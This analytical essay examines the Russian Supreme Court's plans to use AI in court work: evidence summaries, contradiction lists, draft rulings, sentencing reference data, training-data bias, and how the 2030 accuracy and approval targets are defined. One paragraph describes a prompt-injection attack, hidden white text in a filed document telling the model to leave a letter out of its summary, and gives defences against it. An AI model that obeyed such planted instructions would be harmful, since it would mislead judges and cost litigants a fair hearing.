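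Officials have so far given figures for time, not for precision or recall. Besides faster hearing records, the Concept has a target of resolving standard cases 20–30% sooner. A tool that found only 60% of contradictions could meet that target, perhaps more easily than one that found them all, since each extra contradiction takes time to resolve. The head of the St Petersburg courts' press service told reporters that the city's courts were satisfied with UNICA-AI and had sent their first conclusions to the Judicial Department. Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of a transcription tool, because users often notice its mistakes, but it is a poor measure of a search for contradictions.

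The court plans a more formal evaluation. CNews reports that officials will assess the first results with special metrics before extending the services, but doesn't specify the metrics. It also reports that the pilot is due in the first quarter of 2027, immediately before the general release. Transcription has been in testing since the spring of 2026, so this pilot presumably covers the newer services. If it includes the analysis of case files, the court will have about three months to measure how much the tool misses and correct it.

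Any result would also have to include the model's name and version, since another model may miss different things. According to Российская газета, Krasnov said on 29 September that the Supreme Court was already using five large language models, one more than he had mentioned in New Delhi. The newspaper doesn't explain the difference.

### A closed network and a log

Kunev announced three technical rules to counter cyberattacks, РАПСИ reported. The court services must run only on a closed network, nobody may transfer their data to public clouds, and the system must record every interaction between a user and the software for later checks. Krasnov had named cyberattacks and threats to confidentiality among the risks to courts during a visit to Belarus in June, РАПСИ reported at the time.

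On a closed network, the language model runs on servers that the court system controls, and the case file never leaves them. The court therefore needs its own copy of a model and can't use one offered only over the internet. That copy isn't updated with new law automatically, but with RAG, staff can add a new ruling to the collection without retraining the model.

The law may narrow the choice further. Russia's framework law on AI creates a class of "sovereign" models, which Russian companies must develop from start to finish, and a class of "national" models, which may have foreign components. AI Atlas explains that the government will decide when users may use only these models. Models in both classes must comply with Russian rules on keeping data in the country.

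The ban on public clouds addresses a real temptation to put confidential files into public chatbots. Mikhail Morozov, a manager at the drilling company BurService, said that 77% of employees pass confidential information to such chatbots and that the volume of data Russian companies send to them grew thirtyfold in 2025. АПН quotes these figures without giving their source, so they are a rough indication at best. Still, a judge with twenty minutes for a case could turn to a faster chatbot on their phone if the official assistant is slow. The closed network protects only the files that stay inside it, so the official tool has to be good enough that judges don't look for another.

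A closed network also does not keep out hostile text, because the parties supply the documents. A party could add a line to an electronic document in white text on a white background, instructing the model to leave the letter on page 640 out of its summary. A human reader would not see the line, but the program would extract it with the rest of the text, and the model might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Printing and scanning the document would remove the hidden line, but it would survive electronic filing, which Digital Justice is meant to make normal. Developers can search documents for hidden text and train models to ignore instructions inside them, though neither measure catches every attempt.

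Kunev spoke of recording each interaction, which could mean logging only the judge's question and the program's answer. Such a log would show that the assistant listed no contradiction about the boiler, but not why. To find the cause, an investigator would also need the recognised text of both pages, the passages the search returned, the version of the model and the instructions it received. These would show whether the program misread the 14 as 24, never retrieved the engineer's letter, or retrieved it and left it out. Each failure needs a different repair, and the same fault may have affected every other file the program processed that month.

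## Where does analysing evidence end and assessing it begin?

An assistant has to choose what to put in its summary even if it reads every date correctly, and Russian law gives much of that choice to the judge. The main rules are in three codes: the Civil Procedure Code for disputes in the courts of general jurisdiction, the Commercial Procedure Code for disputes between businesses, and the Criminal Procedure Code for criminal trials and the investigations that precede them.

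### What the codes ask of a judge

All three codes use the standard of *inner conviction*, under which judges weigh evidence by their own judgement. Article 67 of the Civil Procedure Code and Article 71 of the Commercial Procedure Code require this conviction to come from a comprehensive, full, objective and direct examination of the evidence in the case. Article 17 of the Criminal Procedure Code requires it to be based on all the evidence taken together, and requires judges to follow the law and their conscience.

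Russian law no longer fixes the value of any item of evidence in advance, as it did until the judicial reform of 1864. Before then, a full confession counted as the best possible proof, and when witnesses disagreed, a nobleman's testimony outweighed a commoner's and a man's outweighed a woman's. A program that gave each document a reliability score would partly revive that system if judges came to treat the scores as binding.

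According to Vilkova (2015) in *Свобода оценки доказательств в уголовном судопроизводстве*, free assessment means that nobody may interfere from outside and that the person assessing the evidence has inner freedom, within requirements meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Balakshin (2015) describes criminal procedure's detailed rules for gathering, recording, checking and assessing evidence in *Принцип свободы оценки доказательств*. Balakshin doubts that the legislature was right to call free assessment a principle, and would prefer a set of more specific principles.

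Two duties let others check the judge's work. The first, direct examination, requires the judge to hear the witnesses, read the documents and look at the objects in court, and to base the ruling only on what the court has examined there. The second requires the judge to explain in the ruling why the court accepted some evidence and rejected the rest.

The judge who heard the case must carry out these duties. If a different judge signs the ruling, a higher court must quash it, as РАПСИ reported on 1 December after the Supreme Court had done so. But a judge who sat through the whole hearing would satisfy this rule even if they then took the facts from a machine's summary.

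### Four tests, and what a summary does to them

The codes divide assessment into four tests. Relevance, admissibility and reliability apply to each item, while sufficiency applies to the evidence as a whole. The official distinction between analysis and assessment works only if a program can process a file without applying any of these tests.

Under Article 59 of the Civil Procedure Code, a court accepts only evidence that matters for deciding the case. A program that reduces 300 pages to one has to apply a version of this relevance test, because it must treat most of the file as unimportant. But its search favours passages close in meaning to a query, whereas a judge asks whether an item could help prove or disprove a disputed fact. A bank statement with a cash withdrawal may seem unrelated to a query about repaying a loan, but it could show that the borrower had the money on the day he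 says he repaid it.

Evidence is admissible if the law allows a court to use it. Some facts need a particular kind of proof. For example, a loan of more than 10,000 roubles between individuals must be in writing, and a lender who has no document generally can't use a friend's testimony instead. In criminal cases, Article 75 excludes, among other things, a statement that a suspect gave to investigators without a defence lawyer and then disowned in court.

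Suppose a chronology already contains the entry "14 May, took the money", based on such a statement. If the judge then excludes the record of the interrogation, the entry stays until someone has the program rebuild the chronology. Judges have always had to disregard things they have read, but a chronology makes this harder because it presents a disputed statement as an event.

Evidence passes the reliability test if it corresponds to reality. According to a teaching sheet from Novosibirsk State Technical University, checking this requires finding where an item agrees with other evidence and where it differs. A contradiction list automates the search for differences. Article 87 of the Criminal Procedure Code treats such comparison as part of *proverka* (verification), a separate term from assessment that also covers tracing where evidence came from and obtaining more evidence to support or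 refute it. The code therefore supports the Supreme Court's view that comparing evidence differs from assessing it. But it assigns verification to investigators, prosecutors and the court, so a program that compares testimony is doing part of the court's work.

Judges may need machines most for this test. At a session at Sberbank's corporate university on 28 October, Krasnov warned that criminals use neural networks to falsify digital evidence, according to the Supreme Court's news item. A judge can't identify a well-made fake recording by listening to it. A detector might, but its result would be an opinion on reliability, so it should reach the judge through an expert whom the parties can question rather than as a line in a summary.

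Evidence is sufficient if, taken together, it is enough for a decision. In a criminal case, Article 73 lists what the evidence has to establish, and under Article 302 a conviction can't rest on assumptions. A list of contradictions does little to assess sufficiency, although a contradiction it misses might have been the doubt that should have led to an acquittal. A summary does assess the evidence if it contains a sentence such as "the claimant's documents confirm the debt". Models trained on court rulings are likely to write such sentences, because rulings are full of them. Developers could keep words like "confirm" and "prove" out of summaries, but the program would still be judging relevance when it left evidence out.

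### Whoever sets the search string

Anna Belyakova, of a legal research institute attached to the Russian government, wrote that "whoever sets the search string is in charge", which sums up the case against separating analysis from assessment. Belyakova (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary*, was writing about professional work in general, and argued that the human specialist should be in charge rather than algorithms set by someone else.

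Weighing evidence in court means deciding how much each item counts, and an item the judge never notices counts for nothing. If a judge has twenty minutes and starts with a program's summary, the program largely determines what the judge notices. It then effectively gives zero weight to whatever it leaves out, even though nobody asked it to weigh the evidence.

Other people already influence judges, which someone could argue in defence of AI assistants. Galushko, a lawyer at the Omsk regional bar, describes the forming of inner conviction as a many-sided cognitive process affected by a range of factors (*Влияние участников процесса на внутреннее убеждение судьи*, 2025). Lawyers also select evidence, and they do it to win, but their opponents can read out what they omit. If only the judge sees an AI summary, neither side can point out what it leaves out.

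Supporters' better reply is that judges' human staff have long prepared cases and drafted rulings. Danil Drozd compared AI to these staff in a 2024 dissertation, which the essay *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Human Judges?* (2024) discusses in detail. If AI works as a technical assistant, much like a clerk, Drozd sees no need for substantial new legislation, since little law governs how court staff do their work. An AI that took a more active part in administering justice would need explicit recognition in law.

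The comparison shows that Russian law tolerates preselection, even though it involves weighing: a clerk who leaves out a document also gives it no weight. The law tolerates this because the judge can ask the clerk for reasons, learns over the years which clerks are careless, and remains responsible. In commercial courts, parties can also seek the removal of a judge's assistant who is related to the other side. None of these safeguards carries over easily to software. But clerks also get tired and overlook things, and a good program might omit less than an overworked clerk. A court could test this by giving both the same files from closed cases.

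Supporters can also point out that a judge who doubts a summary can still read the original. That access is important, but it falls short of what the codes require. Article 67 calls for examination of the evidence, and a judge who reads only a summary of a document hasn't examined the document itself. Whether judges read the originals once they have summaries depends on how people behave with machines, which can't be determined from the codes.

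Kunev replies that only the judge decides what a discrepancy means. According to РАПСИ, he also said that the judge alone bears full responsibility for the ruling and that this rule allows no broad interpretation. His answer covers the two dates in the boiler case, but not a discrepancy that the program never reported.

The objection is therefore strong against summaries and much weaker against some other tools. Transcripts, searchable indexes, complete lists of documents and checks of the claimant's arithmetic can contain errors, but they don't involve selecting among the evidence. A list of contradictions is selective, but each entry refers the judge to two original pages. A summary is also selective, and judges will read it instead of the original, at least when they are in a hurry.

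### A receipt for 400,000 roubles

A small loan dispute illustrates the distinction. A lender sues for 900,000 roubles and attaches a signed loan note. The borrower admits taking the money but files a handwritten receipt for 400,000 roubles, apparently signed by the lender. In a later letter, the lender denies signing it.

According to the assistant's summary, the borrower took 900,000 roubles, the parties signed a loan note and they disagree about how much is still due. These statements are all true and cited to the right pages, but the summary omits the receipt.

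The program may have misread the receipt or never retrieved it. It may also have had both the receipt and the lender's letter in its input and left the receipt out of the summary because the letter called it a forgery. If so, the program has in effect decided in the lender's favour the hardest question in the dispute, which is whether the receipt is reliable. The judge can't tell from the summary which of these happened, and the borrower stands to lose 400,000 roubles whichever it was.

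The Concept also provides for AI drafts of rulings, and Ананьева reports that generated drafts may make up 30–50% of procedural documents by 2030. According to РАПСИ, Kunev said that a judge must check the substance of every such draft, including whether the case materials support each circumstance in it. These checks might not reveal the gap, because a draft based on the faulty summary would leave out the receipt.

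The ordinary rules of procedure protect the borrower better. At a hearing, he or his lawyer would ask about the receipt, and the judge would have to look at it. Determining whether the lender signed it takes specialist knowledge, so the court would order an expert examination under Article 79 of the Civil Procedure Code. Both sides may propose questions for the expert, and the court must give reasons if it rejects any.

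The handwriting expert might conclude that the lender probably signed, or that the signature is too short to tell. Neither conclusion binds the judge, who would still have to consider it together with other evidence, such as a withdrawal of 400,000 roubles from the borrower's account that morning, and explain in the ruling why the receipt did or didn't count. Krasnov reserved this assessment for humans, but somebody has to look at the receipt before it can begin.

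If the judge overlooks the receipt and awards the full 900,000 roubles, the borrower has a good ground for appeal, because the ruling gives no reason for rejecting his main evidence. But he has to appeal, and many people never get a hearing at which they could point out the gap. *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Human Judges?* reports that Irina Reshetnikova, a retired judge and specialist in procedure, estimates that courts now resolve 40–60% of civil cases without an oral hearing. Many of these cases involve no real dispute, but in the others the judge's own reading of the file is the main protection.

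One more line would be enough to improve the summary: "The borrower filed a receipt for 400,000 roubles; the lender denies signing it." A list of the documents the summary didn't use would also show that it left out the receipt, but a list of every omitted detail would be as long as the file.

### How far scholars would let the machine go

Russian legal scholars who write about AI in court mostly accept software that searches and sorts, but disagree about whether it should also assess evidence. Anton Chudesenko, of the Institute of State and Law in Moscow, is in favour. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology in the Judicial Process* (2025), he starts with tasks that involve no decisions, such as recording hearings, and says AI might next help to assess and process evidence. It could check the date and form of a transaction, the authenticity of an electronic signature and the calculation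 of a claim, see whether a limitation period has expired, and detect deepfakes.

Several of these tasks suit a machine because someone else can check the answer, for example whether 54,000 roubles is the correct contractual penalty. These tasks are also the easy part of assessment, and none of them would settle whether the lender signed the paper receipt. Chudesenko wants to begin with an experiment that supplements the work of court staff, and admits that standardising cases can lose what is particular to each one.

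*Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Human Judges?* describes Laptev's more far-reaching proposal to give all first-instance cases to AI and keep human judges for appeals. Neznamov distinguishes "surrogate justice", in which AI analyses the facts and decides under human supervision, from "augmented justice", in which AI supplies analysis and drafts and a judge decides. The Concept, at least as written, follows the augmented model.

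Bertovsky's proposal addresses the problem of evidence most directly. Investigators would convert evidence into machine-readable form, and the judge would decide by inner conviction with the help of an AI recommendation and a readable explanation of it. The explanation would help the judge challenge the recommendation, but converting evidence also means choosing which details to record. For example, a form for testimony has a field for when a witness saw the car, but probably none for the long pause before the witness answered.

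The opposing case comes partly from the Supreme Court's own university. In *Technologies Versus Justice*, Burdina and Kornev (2024) argue that deciding whether an assertion is true takes a kind of cognition that only humans have. They say AI only simulates this cognition and should support judges, not replace them. If they are right, no program can apply the reliability test. Their argument is less useful for drawing the line between analysing evidence and assessing it, because a program can leave a receipt out of a summary without judging whether anything is true. They welcome software for processing data and for searching and analysing legal documents, which is the kind of work where such omissions occur.

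The survey essay itself defends the classical guarantees of a fair trial, including independence and the rule that only courts administer justice, and argues that these can't be adapted to AI now or in the near future. This is a strong answer to Laptev, but a weaker objection to an assistant whose output the judge actually checks.

In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Criminal Proceedings*, Natalia Tkacheva (2026) of South Ural State University recommends setting the boundary in a new Criminal Procedure Code article on AI. Under this proposal, judges could use AI to process large volumes of information, find contradictions in the evidence and draft rulings. AI must not replace the judge's direct perception of evidence in court, and judges should not use it when analysing evidence, classifying the offence or choosing the punishment.

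Taken literally, the two halves of Tkacheva's rule conflict, since finding contradictions is a way of analysing evidence. The second half would also forbid, in criminal cases, the analysis that the Concept plans. She probably means "assessing" rather than "analysing", because she gives inner conviction and conscience as her reasons. But if a specialist can confuse the two words while drafting the rule, busy courts will confuse them too.

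Tkacheva also recommends requiring judges who disagree with the AI's output to justify this in the ruling, but she suggests no special duty for those who agree. This could do harm, because agreeing would take less work than disagreeing, which would give the output a little of the predetermined force that Article 17 denies to all evidence. However, she also insists that the output must not bind judges and that they must study all the evidence themselves.

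### No ban and no express permission

The evidence rules in the three codes neither forbid nor expressly allow a judge to read a machine's summary. Belyakova wrote in 2024 that Russia had no legal act regulating the basics of digital justice. The general principles of the new framework law on AI don't settle the question, and the Concept can't override the codes.

Legality therefore depends on how the judge uses the summary. A judge may use it to locate material in a file before examining the evidence, but in a civil case, relying on it instead of examining the evidence breaches Article 67, even if the summary is accurate. This breach would be hard to prove because the ruling would look the same either way.

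It is less clear whether a program counts as outside influence. Article 8 of the Civil Procedure Code requires that judges work in conditions that exclude such influence, according to the 2016 text on the website of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. It also requires courts to publish any approach that officials or citizens make to a judge about a pending case outside the proceedings. The drafters evidently had letters and telephone calls in mind, not a supplier who changes a model's instructions. Drozd accepts that AI always reflects the views of its developers or those in the texts it learned from, but considers this compatible with judicial independence if people with conflicting interests help design it. Public accounts of the Centre that Kunev heads describe no such arrangement.

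Ukraine's code of judicial ethics expressly allows judges to use AI only where this does not concern the assessment of evidence, as the Ukrainian Supreme Court judge Bernaziuk (2026) explains in *Штучний інтелект у правосудді*. A similar rule in a Russian statute would give legal force to the promise Krasnov made in New Delhi, but the courts would still have to decide whether a summary that leaves out a receipt breaks the rule.

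## Will the assistants steer how judges decide?

After examining all the evidence, a judge still has to decide how the law applies to it, choose a penalty or a sum, and write the ruling. The Concept provides for AI help with each of these tasks. The judge doesn't have to accept the help, but it bears much more directly on the decision than a chronology does.

### Drafts and consistency checks

Kunev said in the talk reported by РАПСИ that the Concept provides for drafting whole rulings or parts of them, checking a text's logic and correcting technical errors. Unlike correcting a case number, drafting the reasons for a ruling can affect the outcome, because the reasons have to support a particular conclusion.

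To produce such a draft, the judge can enter the outcome first ("grant the claim for 500,000 roubles") and have the program write the reasons, or the program can propose an outcome and the judge can correct it. Officials haven't said which they intend. The first method is safer, but judges sometimes discover while writing that they can't justify a conclusion, and a program that writes fluent reasons for any outcome removes that check.

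When the program compares a decision with the Supreme Court's legal positions, it looks for conflicts in what the judge has written. In the boiler case, suppose the judge finds the penalty of 54,000 roubles excessive and cuts it to 20,000. Under a plenary resolution of 2016, a court may reduce a contractual penalty owed by a company only if the company requests and justifies the reduction. If the contractor never asked, a warning would spare both sides an appeal. The judge could confirm the warning in minutes by checking the resolution and the contractor's defence.

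But the contractor may have asked for the reduction, arguing that the workshop stood empty until April and the delay cost the factory nothing. Under the resolution, the judge decides whether to accept that argument. A program that flagged the reduction anyway, because most courts refuse such requests, would present judges' usual practice as if it were law. Developers could display warnings about law and warnings about usual practice separately, and a judge should give them very different weight.

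### How common a sentence is

A "decision support system" is meant to give judges reference information on legislation, the Supreme Court's explanations and practice in similar cases, including material on punishment in criminal cases. Kunev said this material is only an opinion about the permissible limits of a penalty, not an instruction. He said judges may use it only if they also assess the circumstances and the offender individually, because a penalty isn't justified for a particular person just because it is common.

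The principle is sound, but a figure on a screen can influence a judge who accepts the principle. A simple formula shows how:

final sentence = (1 − w) × the judge's own view + w × the average shown

Here w is the weight the judge gives the average, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose the average for a certain kind of theft is 24 months and w is 0.3. A harsh judge who would have given 36 months now gives 32.4, and a lenient one who would have given 12 now gives 15.6. The gap between them shrinks from 24 months to 16.8. If the two defendants were alike, the smaller gap is fairer.

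If a judge had 6 months in mind because the defendant returned the goods and looks after a disabled parent, the same pull would raise the sentence to 11.4 months. The formula makes the same adjustment whether it is the defendant or the judge who is unusual. Under Kunev's condition, judges would in effect have to set w to zero when the defendant is unusual. The court could test whether they do this by giving some groups of judges a file with the figures and other groups the same file without them. It could also have judges record a provisional sentence before they see any figures.

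Much also depends on which cases count as similar. A search that compares texts will match thefts with similar descriptions, but it may overlook the parent, whom the verdict may mention in only half a line.

### What a model learns from the Supreme Court

The four models in the trials learn from legal positions and leading rulings, as РИА Новости reported. A program works through each text and scores the model on every next word:

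loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

If the Supreme Court wrote "reduce" where the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. The program then adjusts the model slightly to raise that probability. At 0.6, the loss would be about 0.5. After many thousands of rulings, the model becomes more likely to reproduce the court's definitions, its order of argument and, in familiar situations, its outcomes. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the ruling, so the model learns mistaken rulings as readily as correct ones.

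Leading rulings are also an unrepresentative sample. A case usually becomes one because it raised a disputed point of law, while most disputes before a justice of the peace are about who did what. A model trained on them should be better at applying the law of penalties than at working out when the boiler started.

At the end of 2025 the Supreme Court removed explanations based on treaties that Russia had renounced, including those connected with the European Court of Human Rights, according to Krasnov's February report, which the court published. Krasnov told judges not to base their reasoning on international documents that no longer apply, and said the change had not affected the protection of rights. Older rulings contain many references to such documents, and a model trained on those rulings may keep producing the references until developers retrain it.

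### The case for uniform practice

Krasnov also told the courts in February that companies managing blocks of flats must fully compensate residents for poor utility services. If one justice of the peace follows this and a colleague in the next district doesn't, two families with equally cold radiators get different rulings. The second family may have no lawyer to point out the Supreme Court's view. A program that showed the justice that view would help them, and a company that could foresee the result might pay without a trial.

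Pre-trial detention is a stronger example. The Supreme Court wants judges to use house arrest more widely, at least where the alleged offence poses little danger. Krasnov said judges still grant an extremely high share of investigators' requests for detention, even though the number of requests has fallen. A model trained on ordinary detention orders would learn to favour detention, while one trained on the Supreme Court's positions might prompt judges to consider why house arrest wouldn't be enough. Increasing the Supreme Court's influence could therefore reduce the number of people jailed before trial.

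The promised fall in reversals is harder to interpret. Krasnov says higher courts reverse or change no more than 5% of rulings. Ananyeva reported that the Concept aims to cut reversals and complaints by 15–20%, which would lower a 5% rate to between 4% and 4.25%. But a reversal rate measures agreement with higher courts. It falls when lower judges make fewer mistakes, but also when they stop disagreeing with higher courts or when appeal judges rely on the same assistant. To distinguish these causes, outside lawyers would have to review a sample of rulings, including some that nobody appealed.

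### Three acquittals in a thousand

The risk of learning from past decisions is clearest in criminal cases, where acquittals made up about 0.3% of verdicts in the first half of 2026, according to Judicial Department statistics reported by РБК.

Courts don't convict everyone else. The Federal Chamber of Lawyers told РАПСИ that 15–20% of the criminal cases that reach the courts each year end without a verdict, on what lawyers call non-rehabilitating grounds. One such ground is reconciliation with the victim, which spares the accused a conviction but doesn't clear them. Many defendants also admit the charge. The low acquittal rate therefore doesn't prove that there are wrongful convictions. But judges' fear of acquitting could produce the same rate, and a model can't tell from the verdicts which explanation is right.

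Among verdicts alone, there are about 3 acquittals for every 997 convictions. A program that wrote "guilty" every time would match 99.7% of them without recognising a single innocent person, so overall accuracy is a useless test here. A model that reads the file can do better, but if it has learned the pattern of past verdicts, it starts from those odds:

odds of acquittal = (3 / 997) × how many times more common a feature is in acquittals

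Suppose the only eyewitness has withdrawn their statement, and such withdrawals are 50 times more common in cases that ended in acquittal than in those that ended in conviction. The odds of acquittal rise to about 0.15, a probability of 13%. Conviction would still be by far the more likely continuation of the text. A judge has to reason differently, because Article 14 of the Criminal Procedure Code requires doubts that can't be removed to count in the defendant's favour, however rarely other judges have acquitted.

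How far this applies to the court's models depends on their training data. Krasnov spoke of legal positions and leading rulings, not every verdict, and a narrower collection would weaken the effect. But Russian courts publish many rulings online, so a general model may have been trained on thousands of convictions before the court began its own training. A search for similar cases among ordinary verdicts would also return almost only convictions.

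A model trained on appeal outcomes could learn to treat acquittals as suspect. Courts tried 540,962 criminal cases in 2025, only 643 of them with a jury, according to Nikolai Timoshin, the Supreme Court's deputy chairman for criminal cases, the news agency Интерфакс reported in October. Higher courts overturned the acquittals of 81.5% of the people juries had cleared, up from 70% in 2024, and the figure has not been below 65% since 2021. Based on these numbers, a program built to warn judges about likely reversals would mark a jury acquittal as a probable mistake.

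РАПСИ reported that Timoshin called the figures a cause for concern and that the Supreme Court has proposed that faults in jury selection should no longer be a ground for overturning an acquittal. If parliament agrees, the older appeal rulings will become misleading training material. Developers would have to find and remove them, or the model could keep flagging to judges a ground that no longer exists.

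### When explanations become "guiding"

The assistants are arriving just as the Supreme Court gains more power over how lower courts interpret the law. Federal Constitutional Law No. 3-ФКЗ of 4 August 2026 describes the plenum's explanations as "guiding" for all lower courts, the news agency НИА-Федерация reported. The law took effect on 4 September, according to Garant, the day after Krasnov approved the AI Concept. The court initiated the change itself when its plenum voted on 21 May to send a bill to parliament, according to its *Постановление Пленума Верховного Суда Российской Федерации № 17* (2026).

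The word "guiding" may change little, because nobody in the courts doubted that the explanations were binding, according to the bill's explanatory note. But the plenum can now summon the presidents of regional and higher courts to report on how their courts take its positions into account, according to РАПСИ. In February, Putin had called for a system to monitor compliance and for a response whenever a court ignores a plenary resolution.

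Российская газета put it more bluntly in July, writing that judges who don't keep up with the positions risk losing their posts. That is the newspaper's interpretation, and the amendments that РАПСИ describes contain no such penalty.

A consistency checker would make this monitoring much easier. A higher court usually learns that a judge has departed from its position when somebody appeals, whereas a program could check every draft against that position before the judge signs it. The log that Kunev announced could also show how often a judge dismissed a warning, and a court president might use that number in a report for the plenum. No official has announced this use, but a judge who suspected it would have a reason to follow a warning even when it was wrong, for instance in the dispute over the empty workshop.

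The assistants could speed up legal change that comes from the Supreme Court, but would probably slow change that starts in the lower courts. Российская газета complains that judges often go on deciding in the old way after the Supreme Court issues a new explanation, and learn only after several reversals. An assistant could bring the new position to every judge the next morning. But a supreme court often discovers that a rule works badly because a lower judge refused to apply it to an awkward case and explained why. If the assistant's warning persuades that judge to apply the rule, the case may never reach the higher court. The system could preserve such objections by letting judges record why they depart from a position and sending their reasons to the Supreme Court, without holding them against anyone.

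### Independence from whom?

The Supreme Court holds that judicial independence needs strengthening. In the February report, Krasnov called for strict selection of candidates to raise standards of independence, impartiality and resistance to any external pressure. He also listed judicial independence among the values for the common BRICS document, РАПСИ reported. According to the February report, justice must also rest on the law and on the practice of the Supreme Court.

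Krasnov can hold both views if independence means freedom from officials, businesses and litigants, but not from pressure within the judiciary. He reported, for example, that regional court judges now do their traineeships only at the Supreme Court, which promotes uniform practice and lets the court assess the regions' personnel. The people who define correct practice therefore also assess the candidates for promotion.

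In *Kudeshkina v. Russia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Olga Kudeshkina, a Moscow judge dismissed for publicly accusing her court's president of pressuring her over a criminal case. The European Court found that the dismissal violated her freedom of expression and could discourage other judges from speaking out. This is a single, old case, but the new reporting duty relies on the same relationship between a judge and a court president.

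Russia has since left the jurisdiction of that court, which Krasnov's report calls politicised. The United Nations continues to scrutinise Russia. On 6 October, its Human Rights Council extended the mandate of its special rapporteur on Russia for another year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mandate of the UN Special Rapporteur on Russia Extended for Another Year* (2026). Russia had proposed an amendment to delete the renewal but withdrew it. The mandate covers human rights in the country generally, so its renewal is not a finding about judges.

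Political cases show the limits of aiming for uniform rulings. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) mentions four journalists who appeared before a Moscow court in April 2025, accused of taking part in an "extremist" organisation founded by the late opposition politician Alexei Navalny. A Moscow court had banned Navalny's organisations as extremist in 2021. A program that checked a draft conviction against existing rulings would treat the ban as settled and might well find the draft consistent. It would not assess whether the ban was just, and it would warn a judge whose draft rejected the ban as unjust.

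### Counting judges' errors

The Concept also provides for AI that analyses many rulings together. Kunev said it would summarise court practice, identify repeated errors and group the reasons why higher courts reverse or change decisions. The Supreme Court could then see which questions need an explanation and choose topics for its reviews or for training courses. If two hundred judges made the same mistake about penalties, for example, an unclear resolution may well be the cause, and rewriting it would be better than reversing each decision separately.

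He added that the purpose is to analyse trends, not to assess the work of a particular judge by a single indicator. There is a good statistical reason for this restraint. Suppose that higher courts reverse 5% of appealed rulings on average, and that a judge of exactly average quality has 20 rulings appealed in a year. The chance that at least two are reversed is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

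About one in four average judges would therefore have a reversal rate of 10% or more, double the norm, through bad luck alone. Judges who hear difficult cases would look even worse.

Kunev's assurance would still allow a rating of judges built from several indicators, such as reversals, speed and dismissed warnings, or a list of judges whose rulings most often depart from the legal positions. The analysis he described doesn't need judges' names, since the Supreme Court can find an unclear rule without knowing who misread it. Removing the names before the rulings enter the system would protect judges better than the assurance does.

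## Will a human judge catch the machine's mistakes?

The Concept sets seven numerical targets for 2030, one of which is fewer reversals. Парламентская газета's *Более 95% судей в России начнут использовать ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) lists them all.

| Measure | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Judges who use AI services regularly | more than 95% |
| Hearing records prepared with AI | more than 90% |
| Drafts of procedural documents generated with AI | 30–50% |
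| Accuracy in analysing evidence and finding contradictions | more than 90% |
| Drafts that judges approve without substantial edits | at least 80% |
| Time to resolve simple, standard cases | 20–30% shorter |
| Complaints and reversed or changed rulings | 15–20% fewer |

The 95% target is a share of judges, though some reports call it a share of courts. A target for judges is much more demanding, because a court could count as a user if one secretary transcribed hearings with AI.

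АПН probably misread the accuracy target when it reported in September that AI would "almost completely" take over the analysis of evidence. A tool could be right nine times out of ten even if judges gave it only a few files a year.

Courts could meet the target for faster cases without using AI on evidence. Kunev wants the software to check claims before people file them, РАПСИ reported. It could point out that a claim for money lacks proof that the claimant first sent the other side a demand, or that the court fee is wrong. Correcting such claims early would save everyone time, and a clerk can easily verify the program's answer.

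Five of the seven targets concern use, speed, or complaints and reversals. The other two, accuracy and approval without edits, come closest to measuring the quality of the assistants' work, but neither shows how often a judge catches a mistake.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Парламентская газета says the target is to raise accuracy to more than 90%, but it gives no starting figure and does not define accuracy. The definition matters because real contradictions are rare among the statements a program compares.

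Suppose a file contains 1,000 pairs of statements, and the statements in 20 of those pairs contradict each other. A tool that classifies 90% of both the contradictory and the consistent pairs correctly would find 18 contradictions and miss 2. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the other 980 pairs, or 98. The judge would receive a list of 116 pairs, of which about one in six is a real contradiction.

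Other definitions of 90% describe very different tools:

| What the tool achieves on this file | Contradictions found (of 20) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| It is right about 90% of each kind of pair | 18 | 98 |
| It reports nothing, and is right about 98% of all pairs | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of the entries on its list are real | 9, for example | 1 |
| It finds 90% of contradictions, and 90% of its entries are real | 18 | 2 |

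The tool that reports nothing is useless, yet it would easily exceed a target for overall accuracy. A judge would want the last definition, which requires the tool to classify 978 of the 980 harmless pairs correctly, or 99.8%, so "more than 90%" would greatly understate how hard the task is.

A program usually gives each pair a score for how likely it is to be a contradiction, and reports the pairs above a threshold. If developers lower the threshold, the program misses fewer contradictions but raises more false alarms. If the judge needs a minute to check the two pages behind each entry, a list of 116 takes almost two hours, and a judge who finds the first fifteen entries harmless may well stop before reaching the sixteenth.

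A short, accurate list creates a different problem, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A judge who has found no error in fifty summaries has a similar reason to look less carefully at the next one, although reading a case file is different from searching pictures.

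A judge could still do better with the tool than without it. Suppose a tired judge who reads the file without help notices 12 of the 20 contradictions. A judge who relied entirely on the tool in the first row would see 18, as long as they worked through the whole list. If they also read the file and noticed 60% of what the tool had missed, they would overlook an average of 0.8 contradictions (20 × 0.1 × 0.4). The assistant is most valuable when the judge also reads the file, but in an overworked court it could be an improvement even if it replaced some of that reading. That depends on how many contradictions Russian judges notice now.

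"Analysing evidence" is harder to score than finding contradictions. Two experienced lawyers can disagree about whether a summary should mention a receipt, so the testers would first have to agree on what a correct summary contains. Lawyers for each side could mark the facts they expect it to include, and the testers could count how many of each side's facts the program left out.

### Good drafts and unread drafts

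The target for drafts is that judges approve at least 80% of them without substantial edits. This target has a more basic fault, because a judge can approve a draft either because it is good or because there was no time to read it properly.

If judges make substantial edits only when they find a serious error, then:

share approved = 1 − (share of drafts with a serious error × share of those drafts in which the judge catches it)

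Very different courts can therefore report the same result:

| Drafts with a serious error | Caught by the judge | Approved without substantial edits | Faulty drafts signed, as a share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | all | 80% | none |
| 40% | half | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | a quarter | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | none | 100% | 20% |

The court in the last row has the best score, but its judges catch none of the machine's mistakes. A court president could improve the score by buying better software or, for less money, by giving judges less time.

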